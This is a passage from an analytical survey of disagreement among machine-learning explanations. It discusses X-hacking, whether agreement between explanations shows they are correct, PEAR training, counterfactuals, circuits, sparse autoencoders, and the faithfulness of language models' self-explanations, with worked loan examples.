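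Li and colleagues tested their method without human participants, and they acknowledge that it needs testing with people. To represent stakeholders who disagree with the model, they ran a further test with random rankings as targets, whose correlations with the coefficients ranged from −0.30 to 0.79. The experiments show that the search can sometimes move a model's ranking towards a given target. This is a necessary first step, but the experiments did not test whether loan officers or doctors would find the result more useful.

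The faithfulness score, which is always measured against the reference model's workings, can also rise without the explanation becoming more accurate. In the example with income and savings, the reference model's coefficients rank income first, while scrambling ranks savings first. With only two features, these opposite rankings give a faithfulness score of −1. Adding the mask raises the score to 1, although scrambling correctly measured each model's reliance on its features both times.

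EXAGREE also reduced what the paper calls subgroup fairness gaps by up to 0.28. These are differences in explanation scores between groups such as men and women. A lender could eliminate these gaps and still approve far fewer women than men.

### X-hacking

A serious objection to choosing a model for its explanation is that people can do so to confirm a prejudice or hide a bias. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) shows how easy this is. It defines X-hacking as deliberately searching for a model that has a desired explanation and acceptable accuracy. The name comes from p-hacking, where researchers try many analyses and report only those with a significant result. An X-hacker doesn't have to falsify anything. The model is real and its SHAP values may be correct, but readers aren't told about the other models the X-hacker tried.

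Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 datasets. They then ran software that builds and tunes models automatically for an hour per dataset, and looked for models that were more accurate than the forest but did not have the forest's most important feature among their own top three. They found no such models for about a third of the datasets, while for roughly another third, the feature was outside the top three in almost every more accurate model. On a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

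A second search looked for accuracy and the desired explanation at the same time. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

A default random forest is a fairly easy standard to meet, and fewer models might have qualified if they had needed an error within 5% of the best. The SHAP values came from only 50 background cases and 100 test cases, so sampling noise may have pushed some features out of the top three. A dishonest analyst could still report such a result, though the noise would be a problem for an honest one.

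Sharma and colleagues found that a feature is easy to manipulate if other features carry the same information. If all the features are independent, they write, one can't change the SHAP values without changing accuracy. The example with income and savings is consistent with this, since reversing two independent features increased error by 2.25%. A tolerance of 5% would still allow an analyst to reverse them.

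Shared information can also hide a bias completely. Suppose a lender's records contain each applicant's sex and a household status that matched sex for every past applicant. As with the two copies of income, the lender can move all the weight from sex to household status without changing any past score. Sex falls from the top of the ranking to an attribution of zero, but women with the same records get the same scores as before. An auditor who reads the new explanation learns that the model doesn't use recorded sex, and may wrongly conclude that it treats men and women alike.

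EXAGREE and X-hacking solve the same mathematical problem. They look for a model whose explanation is as close as possible to a chosen one, while keeping the error below a limit. The algorithm treats a doctor's knowledge and a manager's prejudice the same way. A manager who believes that age matters most can ask for a model that ranks age at the top, and then cite the ranking as proof. If reliance on age varies widely among the models below the error limit, a manager who thinks age is irrelevant could use the same data to get a model that ranks it near the bottom.

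### When selection is defensible

One defence of choosing a model that matches stakeholders' expectations is that it really does rely on the expected features and predicts about as well as the original. Choosing it therefore differs from giving a false explanation, or from keeping the original model and picking a convenient explanation method. The lender also has to choose among the good models somehow, and a random seed is not obviously a better basis than a loan officer's judgement. Heile and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets let people use domain knowledge and preferences that would be hard to write into a training objective. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists ethical constraints, the conventions of a field and stakeholders' understanding among the legitimate grounds for choosing.

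This reply works if the lender uses the selected model to make decisions. If the lender keeps the original model and takes only the explanation from the selected one, the explanation describes factors that may not have decided the case, which the CFPB's rule doesn't allow.

The preference also needs a reason that concerns how the model should work. A lender could prefer the model that relies on tax-office income because applicants can overstate their income when they report it themselves. The reply fails if the lender also claims that tax-office income predicts repayment better. The ranking can't support this claim, because the lender chose the model for having that ranking.

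To avoid discrimination, the lender should search for a model whose decisions discriminate less, and check those decisions directly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set may be considerably more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. A low attribution for sex would be a poor target for the search, as the example with household status shows.

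Disclosure helps outsiders tell the two practices apart. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many plausible models and compare their attributions with the reported one. An extreme value would be consistent with X-hacking, but also with a choice that the lender made openly and for a good reason, so the reviewer also needs to know why the lender made that choice. Analysts could also register their choice of models and settings before they begin. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice, though anyone who had would have little reason to reveal it.

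Even an honest and open search can't satisfy everyone. Li and colleagues set out to find a separate model for each stakeholder, but a lender normally uses one model to decide an application. If the loan officer and the risk manager each prefer a different model and receive an explanation of it, at least one of them is reading about a model that wasn't used for the decision.

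## Whether agreement shows that an explanation is correct

When several explanations of a loan refusal all put debt first, most people would take debt to be the real reason. The same reasoning applies to witnesses, since two people who have never spoken are unlikely to tell the same false story. For explanations, the argument runs as follows:

1. Independent methods, or independently trained models, are unlikely to make the same error.
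2. These explanations agree.
3. So they are probably correct.

Suppose a decision has one correct top feature out of ten. Each of two methods finds it 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.36, and both pick the same wrong feature with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.018. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time. Other assumptions give much less:

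| How the two methods err | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| Independently, over nine wrong features | 95% |
| The second copies the first half of the time | 70% |
| Independently, but always on the same wrong feature | 69% |
| The second always copies the first | 60% |

The third row could apply if one wrong feature closely resembles the right one, as reported income resembles tax-office income. Agreement also raises the probability that the methods are right only if each is better than chance. If each finds the right feature only 10% of the time, agreement leaves the probability at 10%.

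### Methods and models that share their errors

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five attribution methods on two language models and five text datasets. The highest agreement, a Kendall coefficient of 0.97, was between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, a version of SHAP based on Integrated Gradients. They left such pairs out of their averages because similarity between the algorithms inflates agreement. The remaining pairs averaged 0.43 on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer.

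On short film reviews, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. If agreement measured correctness, at least one of these methods would have to explain the LSTM well and DistilBERT poorly. That is possible, but the LSTM may instead be closer to linear, in which case the two methods compute nearly the same thing. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging a new method by its correlation with established ones.

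Sarpong and Commey require two methods to share their choices for a disagreement between them to be informative, but shared choices make agreement less informative. Two methods that share their baseline and all their other choices should agree, so their agreement shows little more than that the software works. Agreement between methods that share few choices is more surprising, and it suggests that the answer doesn't depend much on which method's question one asks.

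Models can share errors too, because they learn from the same data. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) added high-frequency noise to every recording of sick chickens in a dataset, then trained four networks of different types to detect disease. The networks' accuracies ranged from 94% to 99%. In most of the contaminated recordings, the explanations of the networks agreed that the noise was important. Removing the regions they agreed on in those recordings lowered the networks' confidence by an average of 0.45 to 0.85, depending on the network. The explanations had correctly identified what the networks used, even though the noise was not a symptom of disease. Similarly, if a lender's staff updated the phone number of every borrower who fell behind, every accurate model might rely on recent changes of number.

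Madabushi and colleagues propose a test for such cases. They shift each network's highlighted regions along the recording by a random amount and count how much agreement remains. Constant noise looks the same after any shift, so all the agreement remains and the test discounts it. If all four networks highlight a cough that fills 5% of the recording, only about 0.05³, or one part in 8,000, of their agreement remains. The test flagged 81 of the 121 contaminated recordings and 19 of the 139 others. But it detects constant sounds, which need not be spurious, so it would flag a continuous wheeze and miss a brief click from faulty equipment.

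### Agreement and the true process

The best evidence for the argument comes from Wang and colleagues, who simulated 81 datasets and so knew the process that generated each one. For each dataset, they took ten accurate models, all within 3 percentage points of the best, and ranked the features in each model by average absolute attribution. They measured agreement as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models' rankings.

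They measured closeness to the truth in two ways. Strength alignment is the correlation between an explanation's ranking and the ranking the same method gives for the true process. Direction alignment is how often the explanation correctly implies whether changing a feature would raise or lower the outcome. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlates with each kind of alignment.

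| | SHAP: strength | SHAP: direction | LIME: strength | LIME: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between explanations | 0.792 | 0.326 | 0.695 | 0.217 |
| Agreement between predictions | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.131 |

The correlation of 0.792 means that SHAP's ranking tended to be closer to the true one on datasets where the models' rankings agreed more, not that agreeing explanations are right 79% of the time. The correlation for direction is weak, at 0.326, and accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Agreement therefore gives a lender less reason to conclude that a feature helps or hurts repayment than that it matters.

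Some of the correlation for strength follows from geometry. By the limit derived earlier for faithfulness and plausibility, two rankings with a correlation of s can't both have a correlation above √((1 + s)/2) with the truth. If s is 0, at least one has a correlation of 0.71 or below with the truth. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate both explanations can be, but two identical rankings may still both be the reverse of the true one. Wang and colleagues likewise treat low agreement as a warning and say that high agreement does not guarantee a correct explanation.

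The design of the simulations also favours the argument. The data came directly from the true process, so they contained no recording error, like the chicken noise, that the models could all rely on. The true ranking also came from the same explanation method, so the results can't show whether SHAP or LIME measures the right thing.

Evidence from images supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021) combined explanations from many image classifiers and found that the result was close to the outline people had drawn around the main object. This is reassuring if the classifiers should rely on the object, but the outline doesn't show which pixels a classifier used.

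Agreement may also depend on how easy the data are. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared the top features of six types of classifier. On all five datasets, the classifiers' top features agreed more for labels where a few features had most of the weight. A dominant feature makes agreement likely whether it is a real cause or, like the added noise, an accident of data collection.

### Does more data help?

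Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained models on samples that doubled in size from 16 cases and explained them with SHAP. They compared each explanation with a consensus, the average of all the models' SHAP values at the largest sample size. On three of the five datasets, similarity to the consensus rose with sample size (Spearman correlations of 0.77 for COMPAS, 0.86 for diabetes records and 0.88 for a heart study). With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied widely.

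Models trained on the largest samples helped to define the consensus, so it was not an independent standard, and similarity to it was bound to rise somewhat as sample size grew. The result shows that the models converged, but not that they converged on the truth. More recordings with the same added noise would presumably have made the chicken models agree more too.

The German Credit results are a clearer warning against treating agreement as evidence. Even with all the data, the three selected models predicted repayment no better than guessing, or hardly better. Yet the similarity of their explanations to the consensus was high for the smallest samples, then fell and rose again as the samples grew. Because the models can't predict repayment, agreement between their explanations is not evidence about repayment.

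Thackshanaramana's reliability check, which uses the agreement of four models to predict whether a fifth will agree, has the same limitation. Thackshanaramana presents the score as a measure of how consistently explanations reflect the signal in the data, but the fifth model learned from the same data as the other four.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* introduces a training method called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), which penalises a neural network when two explanation methods disagree about it. The quantity to minimise is

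L = (1 − λ) × (prediction loss) − λ × [μ × s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ) × p(E₁, E₂)]

E₁ and E₂ are the two explanations, s is their Spearman correlation, and p is their Pearson correlation, which compares attribution values instead of ranks. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ sets how much each correlation counts within the agreement term. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a mistake. The researchers used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanations during training, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation so that the loss would be differentiable.

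On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. The table shows the loss of accuracy on all three datasets for λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75. The last column is the relative increase in the network's error rate.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network without PEAR | Network with PEAR | Increase in error |
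|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 11% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 7% |

The paper considers this increase in error acceptable because the networks still beat a linear model. But on California Housing, PEAR removed half of the network's advantage over the linear model. On two of the three datasets, the increase exceeds the 5% tolerance that Li and colleagues use to count models as equally good.

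The researchers also checked whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature appeared in the top five. A random ranking would include one about 99% of the time. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, PEAR lowered this rate or left it unchanged for all six methods. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, the rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, it rose for five of the six methods, including SHAP, where it went from 8.7% to 20.4%. The paper concludes that PEAR doesn't corrupt explanations. That conclusion is fair for Bank Marketing and Electricity, but the test is easy to pass because it doesn't check whether the real features are in the right order.

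PEAR also made the networks closer to linear, which can make explanations agree without any of them being wrong. With the lender's earlier score, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5 × x₂, the gradient ranked savings first for the applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranked income first. Suppose training replaces this score with 0.6 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂. The gradient is now (0.6, 0.5) and Integrated Gradients gives (1.2, 0.5), so both rank income first, and both are right about the new model. But if repayment actually stops improving above an income of 1, both would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a higher income makes this applicant more likely to repay.

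Linearity can't be the whole explanation, however. A standard penalty on large weights made the networks similarly close to linear and hardly improved agreement.

### Combining explanations and removing the causes of conflict

Another approach merges the explanations without changing the model. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) takes a weighted average of the rankings from five methods, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. This weighting assumes that the methods are independent, but two of the five are versions of SHAP. Suppose two methods have an agreement of 0.3, so each gets half the weight. If the analyst adds a near-copy of the first method, with an agreement of 0.9 with the original and 0.3 with the second method, the first method and its near-copy together get 73% of the weight, even though the near-copy adds no new evidence.

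Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a case from the most similar past cases. With local explanations, which cover single predictions, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the rankings on seven of eight datasets. With global explanations, it brought no clear improvement. But in the same test, the local version of AGREE beat a model that weights all features equally on only two datasets and did worse on three. The test therefore provides little evidence that the combined explanations identify the important features.

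*WISCA* (2025) also merges several methods, but gives less weight to attributions for predictions that are uncertain or far from the actual value. A method therefore gains no extra weight by being nearly the same as another, but an accurate prediction can still have a poor explanation.

Two more recent methods try to remove the reasons for disagreement. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that when one explains groups of features, methods disagree because of interactions between the groups. Consider the earlier score of 3 × income + 2 × education × experience, for an applicant with values of 1, 2 and 2 and a baseline of zero:

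| Method | Income | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the baseline | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove one feature from the full case | 3 | 8 | 8 |

One method ranks income first, and the other two rank it last. If the analyst treats education and experience as one group, all three methods assign 8 to that group and 3 to income. *GRANITE* (2026) instead divides the cases into regions where methods agree. For example, among applicants whose experience is close to 2, the score is roughly 3 × income + 4 × education, which has no interaction term.

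This kind of agreement has a better basis than an average, because the analyst can state why the methods agree. But the grouped explanation is less specific, because it no longer separates education from experience. In the extreme case, an analyst could put all the features in one group, and every method would give that group the full 11 points.

### Agreement that would have occurred anyway

How strongly agreement supports an explanation depends on how much more likely agreement is when the explanation is right than when it is wrong. In the first example, the second method agrees with the first 60% of the time if the first is right, and about 4% of the time if it is wrong. This ratio of 13.5 raises the probability that the first method is right from 60% to 95%. If training makes two methods agree 96% of the time whether or not they have found what drives repayment, the ratio is 1 and their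 agreement doesn't change the probability that they are right.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* suggests that agreement can serve as a sanity check. It can for an ordinary network, but it loses most of its value as a check once the analyst has trained the network to increase it. The higher agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME is more informative because neither was part of the training. It shows that PEAR changed the network more broadly, rather than only making the two methods used in training agree, but it isn't evidence that the network relies on the right features.

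*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that models trained on labels alone made more similar predictions as the dataset grew, perhaps because they were gradually discovering the same pattern. Models that also received the reasons for the labels were consistent from the start, but this could simply be because they had all received the same reasons. Models given the same wrong reasons might agree just as well.

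Explanations can be averaged even when they disagree. If one method ranks tenure first and another ranks it ninth, the average rank is 5, the same as if both had ranked it fifth. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over ten good models brought SHAP's directions somewhat closer to the truth, but serious errors remained. This improvement is a reason to use an average, as it is with retrained models, but combining explanations into a single list is not itself evidence that the list is correct.

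Making explanations agree can also destroy useful information. Bove and colleagues note that some analysts treat conflicting explanations as a sign that a classifier isn't robust, and start their audit from those conflicts. A lender that merges its explanations can keep this information by first recording how much they agree. A lender that uses PEAR would have to train a second network without the penalty and compare the two.

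## Disagreement among explanations that are not feature rankings

Each of the four kinds of disagreement is a mismatch between two rankings, but some explanations aren't rankings. A lender may tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, and a language model may explain its answer in a paragraph of text. Two explanations like these can differ without conflicting. They conflict only if they can't both be true, so one first has to work out what each claims.

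### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that several different changes to the input may each reverse a decision, and that showing people a varied set of these changes may help them more than showing only the smallest one.

In the earlier loan example, the applicant scored −0.80 under model 1 and −0.95 under model 2, and the lender approves scores of −0.40 or more. The table shows how many standard deviations each feature would have to change, on its own, for the applicant to be approved.

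| Change | Needed under model 1 | Needed under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Lower debt | 0.80 | 1.83 |
| Longer tenure | 1.33 | 0.79 |

All three statements about model 1 are true. If one method's explanation is more income and another's is less debt, the two explanations differ but don't contradict each other. They would conflict only if each were also supposed to be the smallest change, measured in the same way.

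Disagreement between models is more serious, since raising income by 0.50 is enough under model 1 but not under model 2. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious which counterfactual to give when equally good models differ. Stakeholders can also disagree, since an applicant wants a change they can make, while the lender may prefer one that doesn't draw attention to a sensitive feature. Errors are easy to detect, even without an interpretable model, because anyone who can run the model on the changed input can see whether the decision changes.

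Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much counterfactual methods differ. Rank-based measures don't work for counterfactuals, because each one is an unordered set of features and the number of features varies. They instead measured disagreement as the share of features in explanation A that are missing from explanation B. If A changes only income and B changes income, debt and tenure, A's disagreement with B is 0 and B's disagreement with A is 2/3. This measure ignores the size of the changes, so two explanations that set the same feature to different values count as agreeing on that feature. For one person in the Adult data, one method changed only capital gain, to 8,614, while another raised it to 28,533 and also changed the person's age.

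The experiment covered 40 tabular datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. Brughmans and colleagues explained 200 cases per model with ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP, and Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules, for a total of 192,000 explanations. On average, at least one of the ten counterfactual algorithms left out a given feature in 99.6% of cases, and at least one included it in 62% to 63% of cases. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that a dishonest lender could easily hide a model's use of sex or race. In the Adult case, some algorithms changed the person's sex or race, but the lender could show the explanation that changed only capital gain.

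The danger is real, but the 99.6% figure exaggerates it. A feature counts as excludable unless all ten algorithms include it, and the algorithm that aims for the fewest changes alters only about 15% of the features, so it leaves out about 85% by itself. Leaving out a feature that the model ignores also hides nothing. Brughmans and colleagues contrast their results with the 100% agreement that Krishna and colleagues found for the top seven features on COMPAS, but that agreement was guaranteed because the dataset has only seven features.

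The type of algorithm mattered more than the model. Together, the algorithms designed to produce realistic cases included 58% of the features for the random forests, while those designed only to keep the change small included 37%. The results for the neural networks were almost the same.

### Mechanisms inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by finding the algorithm it carries out and the neurons that carry it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two possible algorithms are

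(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the right output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ.

Researchers can look for the algorithm in two ways. They can find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers set those neurons to the values they would have for a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

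The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but no network in the tests of hidden-layer size had exactly one circuit interpretation.

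Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or different locations. Such explanations answer the same question, but that doesn't make them contradictory. Each of the 85 circuits can be enough to compute XOR, just as a high income and high savings may each be enough for a loan. Saying that the network uses a particular circuit is a stronger claim, and passing the test doesn't establish it. The count also treats circuits that differ only by one idle connection as separate explanations, so the number of substantially different ones is probably smaller.

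Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. They accept that the problem might disappear in much larger models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor building blocks for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for better ones. It approximates the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

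h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F

The eᵢ are the directions, b is a constant, and most of the zᵢ are zero for any piece of text. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping the number of active directions small. Researchers call the directions features or latents. "Latent" is clearer here because the directions are not input variables like income.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so they matched each latent with a unique partner in the other autoencoder, choosing the matching that made partners as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the weights that detect a latent and once with the weights that write it back into the sum. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner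 both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared. In those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 latents were shared.

Some of the unshared latents picked up real patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The other autoencoder had no similar latent. Some other autoencoder designs were more consistent, and longer training also increased the overlap.

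However, a low share of matching latents can exaggerate the disagreement. For example, one set of latents might point along the four axes of a four-dimensional space, and another along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Each direction in the second set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each direction in the first, so none would count as shared, even though the two sets span the same space.

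Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something like this in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing latents that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents. But together, these unstable latents occupied similar regions in different runs. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the language model was different, the dictionary was half the size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions eᵢ.

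Similar performance doesn't guarantee similar latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Those trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

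These results are hard to place among the four kinds. The language model and the method stay the same and only the random seed changes, so this is disagreement between repeated runs, which the scheme leaves out. If the autoencoder is treated as a model fitted to data, the results show model disagreement instead.

Comparing two different language or image models is even harder, because a direction in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, avoid this problem for image models. They find the 50 reference images that each model places closest to a given image, then count how many the models have in common.

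### Language models' accounts of their own reasons

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences from tabular data. They also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answers with SHAP values for the model's own predictions. Agreement varied with the model and with whether the prompt asked for a reason. Averaged over the three tasks, it ranged from 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 33% for random guessing.

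This is weak evidence about self-knowledge because AlMarri and colleagues asked about a feature's impact "on the classification task". A model could answer correctly from general knowledge about bankruptcy even if its own predictions followed another pattern. The models are also far weaker than current ones, so the percentages provide little evidence about today's systems.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related study of loan defaults, found that language models and gradient-boosted trees ranked the features quite differently. That would be model disagreement if the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

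A more direct way to test a model's explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation reflects the effect on the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. If the word makes no difference, the explanation should not cite it. An explanation that repeated the whole prompt would mention every inserted word, so *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than others. It also warns that the influential words may not be the ones people expect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to whole concepts, comparing each concept's effect on the answer with how often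 the model's explanations cite it.

An explanation can pass such tests without describing how the model reached its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the computation behind the explanation may never have accessed the real cause of the answer. The model might mention "secretly" because the word looks suspicious. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) looks for such cases by computing attributions for the answer and the explanation and checking whether the two depend on the same parts of the input.

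A model can also give two explanations of its own decision that seem inconsistent. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two records described the same thing, then to give both an attribution and a counterfactual. The counterfactuals from ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often left the top-ranked features unchanged, while Claude-4.6's did so less often. Such a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. In the loan example, SHAP ranks debt first under model 1, but the smallest change to a single feature that would change the decision is to income.

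Language models' accounts of their own decisions fit the four kinds of disagreement poorly because the model is also the explanation method. If two language models refuse the same loan and state different reasons, they may have reached the decision in different ways or only described it differently. A conflict between a stated reason and the result of an intervention is easier to interpret, and is the closest equivalent of ground-truth disagreement.

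### A set of verbal explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, extends the idea of the Rashomon set from models to explanations in words. The set contains every explanation E that satisfies two conditions:

d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and L(f_E) ≤ L(f*) + θ

E_S is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and d measures how far E is from it. The model f_E takes E as part of its input, f* is the best model, L is the expected error, and θ is the tolerance.

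Li's method, RashomonLLM, uses three language model agents. The first writes an explanation of the training data, with a random 20% of the features hidden in each round. The second uses the explanation to make predictions, and the third revises the instructions based on the errors. The method runs this loop from differently worded prompts and combines the resulting explanations into one.

To show that an imperfect explanation can be useful, Li simulated credit scores from a simple formula and asked GPT-4o to predict them. The typical error (root mean square) was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The improvement is unsurprising, because the prompt contained an approximate formula for the answer. The result also doesn't show why a model made a particular decision, since "faithful" here means close to the true pattern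 in the data.

Outside simulations, nobody knows E_S, so nobody can check directly whether an explanation belongs to the set. Li's proof that the set isn't empty assumes that an explanation far from the truth can't support near-optimal predictions. The example with two identical copies of income violates this assumption. If repayment really depends on tax-office income, an explanation that credits only self-reported income is wrong but predicts just as well. If d is an ordinary distance, the definition also rules out large disagreements, because two explanations within θ of the truth can be at most 2θ apart.

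### Policies that act in sequences

A policy chooses a series of actions, each of which affects the situations it faces next. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Only the random seed differed between networks. The researchers used software that works out every situation a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the jobs. They then ranked the ten features of the taxi's situation, such as its fuel and position, by the size of the gradients.

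The 82 policies did not all have the same ranking, so this is disagreement between models that meet a stricter standard than similar accuracy. The paper prints only rankings that at least two policies share, and these are quite similar, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.85 between every pair. The top feature in all of them is a flag that marks the end of a run. This flag presumably never changes while the taxi is driving, so the gradient may be measuring sensitivity to a change that the policy never encounters. Policies that choose identical actions can also have different scores, just as loan models that give the same label can.

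Gross and colleagues then gave five of these policies more jobs. With seven jobs, the policies' chances of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. Policies that are indistinguishable on one task can therefore differ greatly on a longer one. The experiment doesn't show that the rankings predict these differences, because it didn't compare these policies with ones that shared a ranking.

In a sequence, it is also harder to decide which rankings to compare, because a feature's importance can change over time. Fuel may matter most when the tank is nearly empty and hardly at all after refuelling, so two rankings from different moments of one journey can differ and both be right.

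### Comparing claims instead of rankings

The four conditions can be adapted by replacing rankings with claims. Model disagreement then means that a claim is true of one good model and false of another, as with the advice to raise income by 0.50. Stakeholder disagreement means that two people expect things that can't both be true. Method disagreement changes the most, because two true claims about the same model can't contradict each other. If two methods produce contradictory claims, at least one of the claims is false. Under this definition, most conflicts between the gradient and SHAP would no longer count as disagreement.

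The ground-truth condition needs a replacement for large networks, because nobody can read a ranking, or any other complete explanation, directly off billions of weights. The XOR network shows that even full knowledge of a tiny network may not single out one explanation. Researchers can still test individual claims, once they have decided what would make two explanations the same:

| Form | A possible meaning of "the same" | A test of one claim |
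|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | similar changes to the same features | run the model on the changed input |
| Circuit | the same algorithm in the same neurons | remove everything outside the circuit |
| Autoencoder latents | close partners, or the same space overall | remove a latent and measure the effect |
| Verbal reasons | the same implied effects on the answer | change the stated reason in the input |
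| Policy attribution | the same ranking in the same situation | change one feature in that situation |

These tests differ in how conclusive they are. Running a deterministic model once is enough to confirm or refute a counterfactual. Removing the rest of a network can show that a circuit is sufficient, but it may not identify a single circuit, since 85 circuits passed that test in a network with six hidden neurons.

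## What each kind of disagreement implies for trust

A loan officer with two conflicting explanations of a refusal has a reason to trust something less, but the explanations may not be what is at fault. The officer relies on four different things:

- the prediction that this applicant would probably not repay
- the model, which has to be accurate and fair across many applicants
- the explanation, which has to be right about what the model did
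- the supplier of the explanation, who chose the method and its settings and decided what to show

An explanation can be correct even when the prediction is wrong. For instance, it might accurately show that the model relied on a debt the applicant has already repaid. A prediction can also turn out to be right when its explanation was badly computed.

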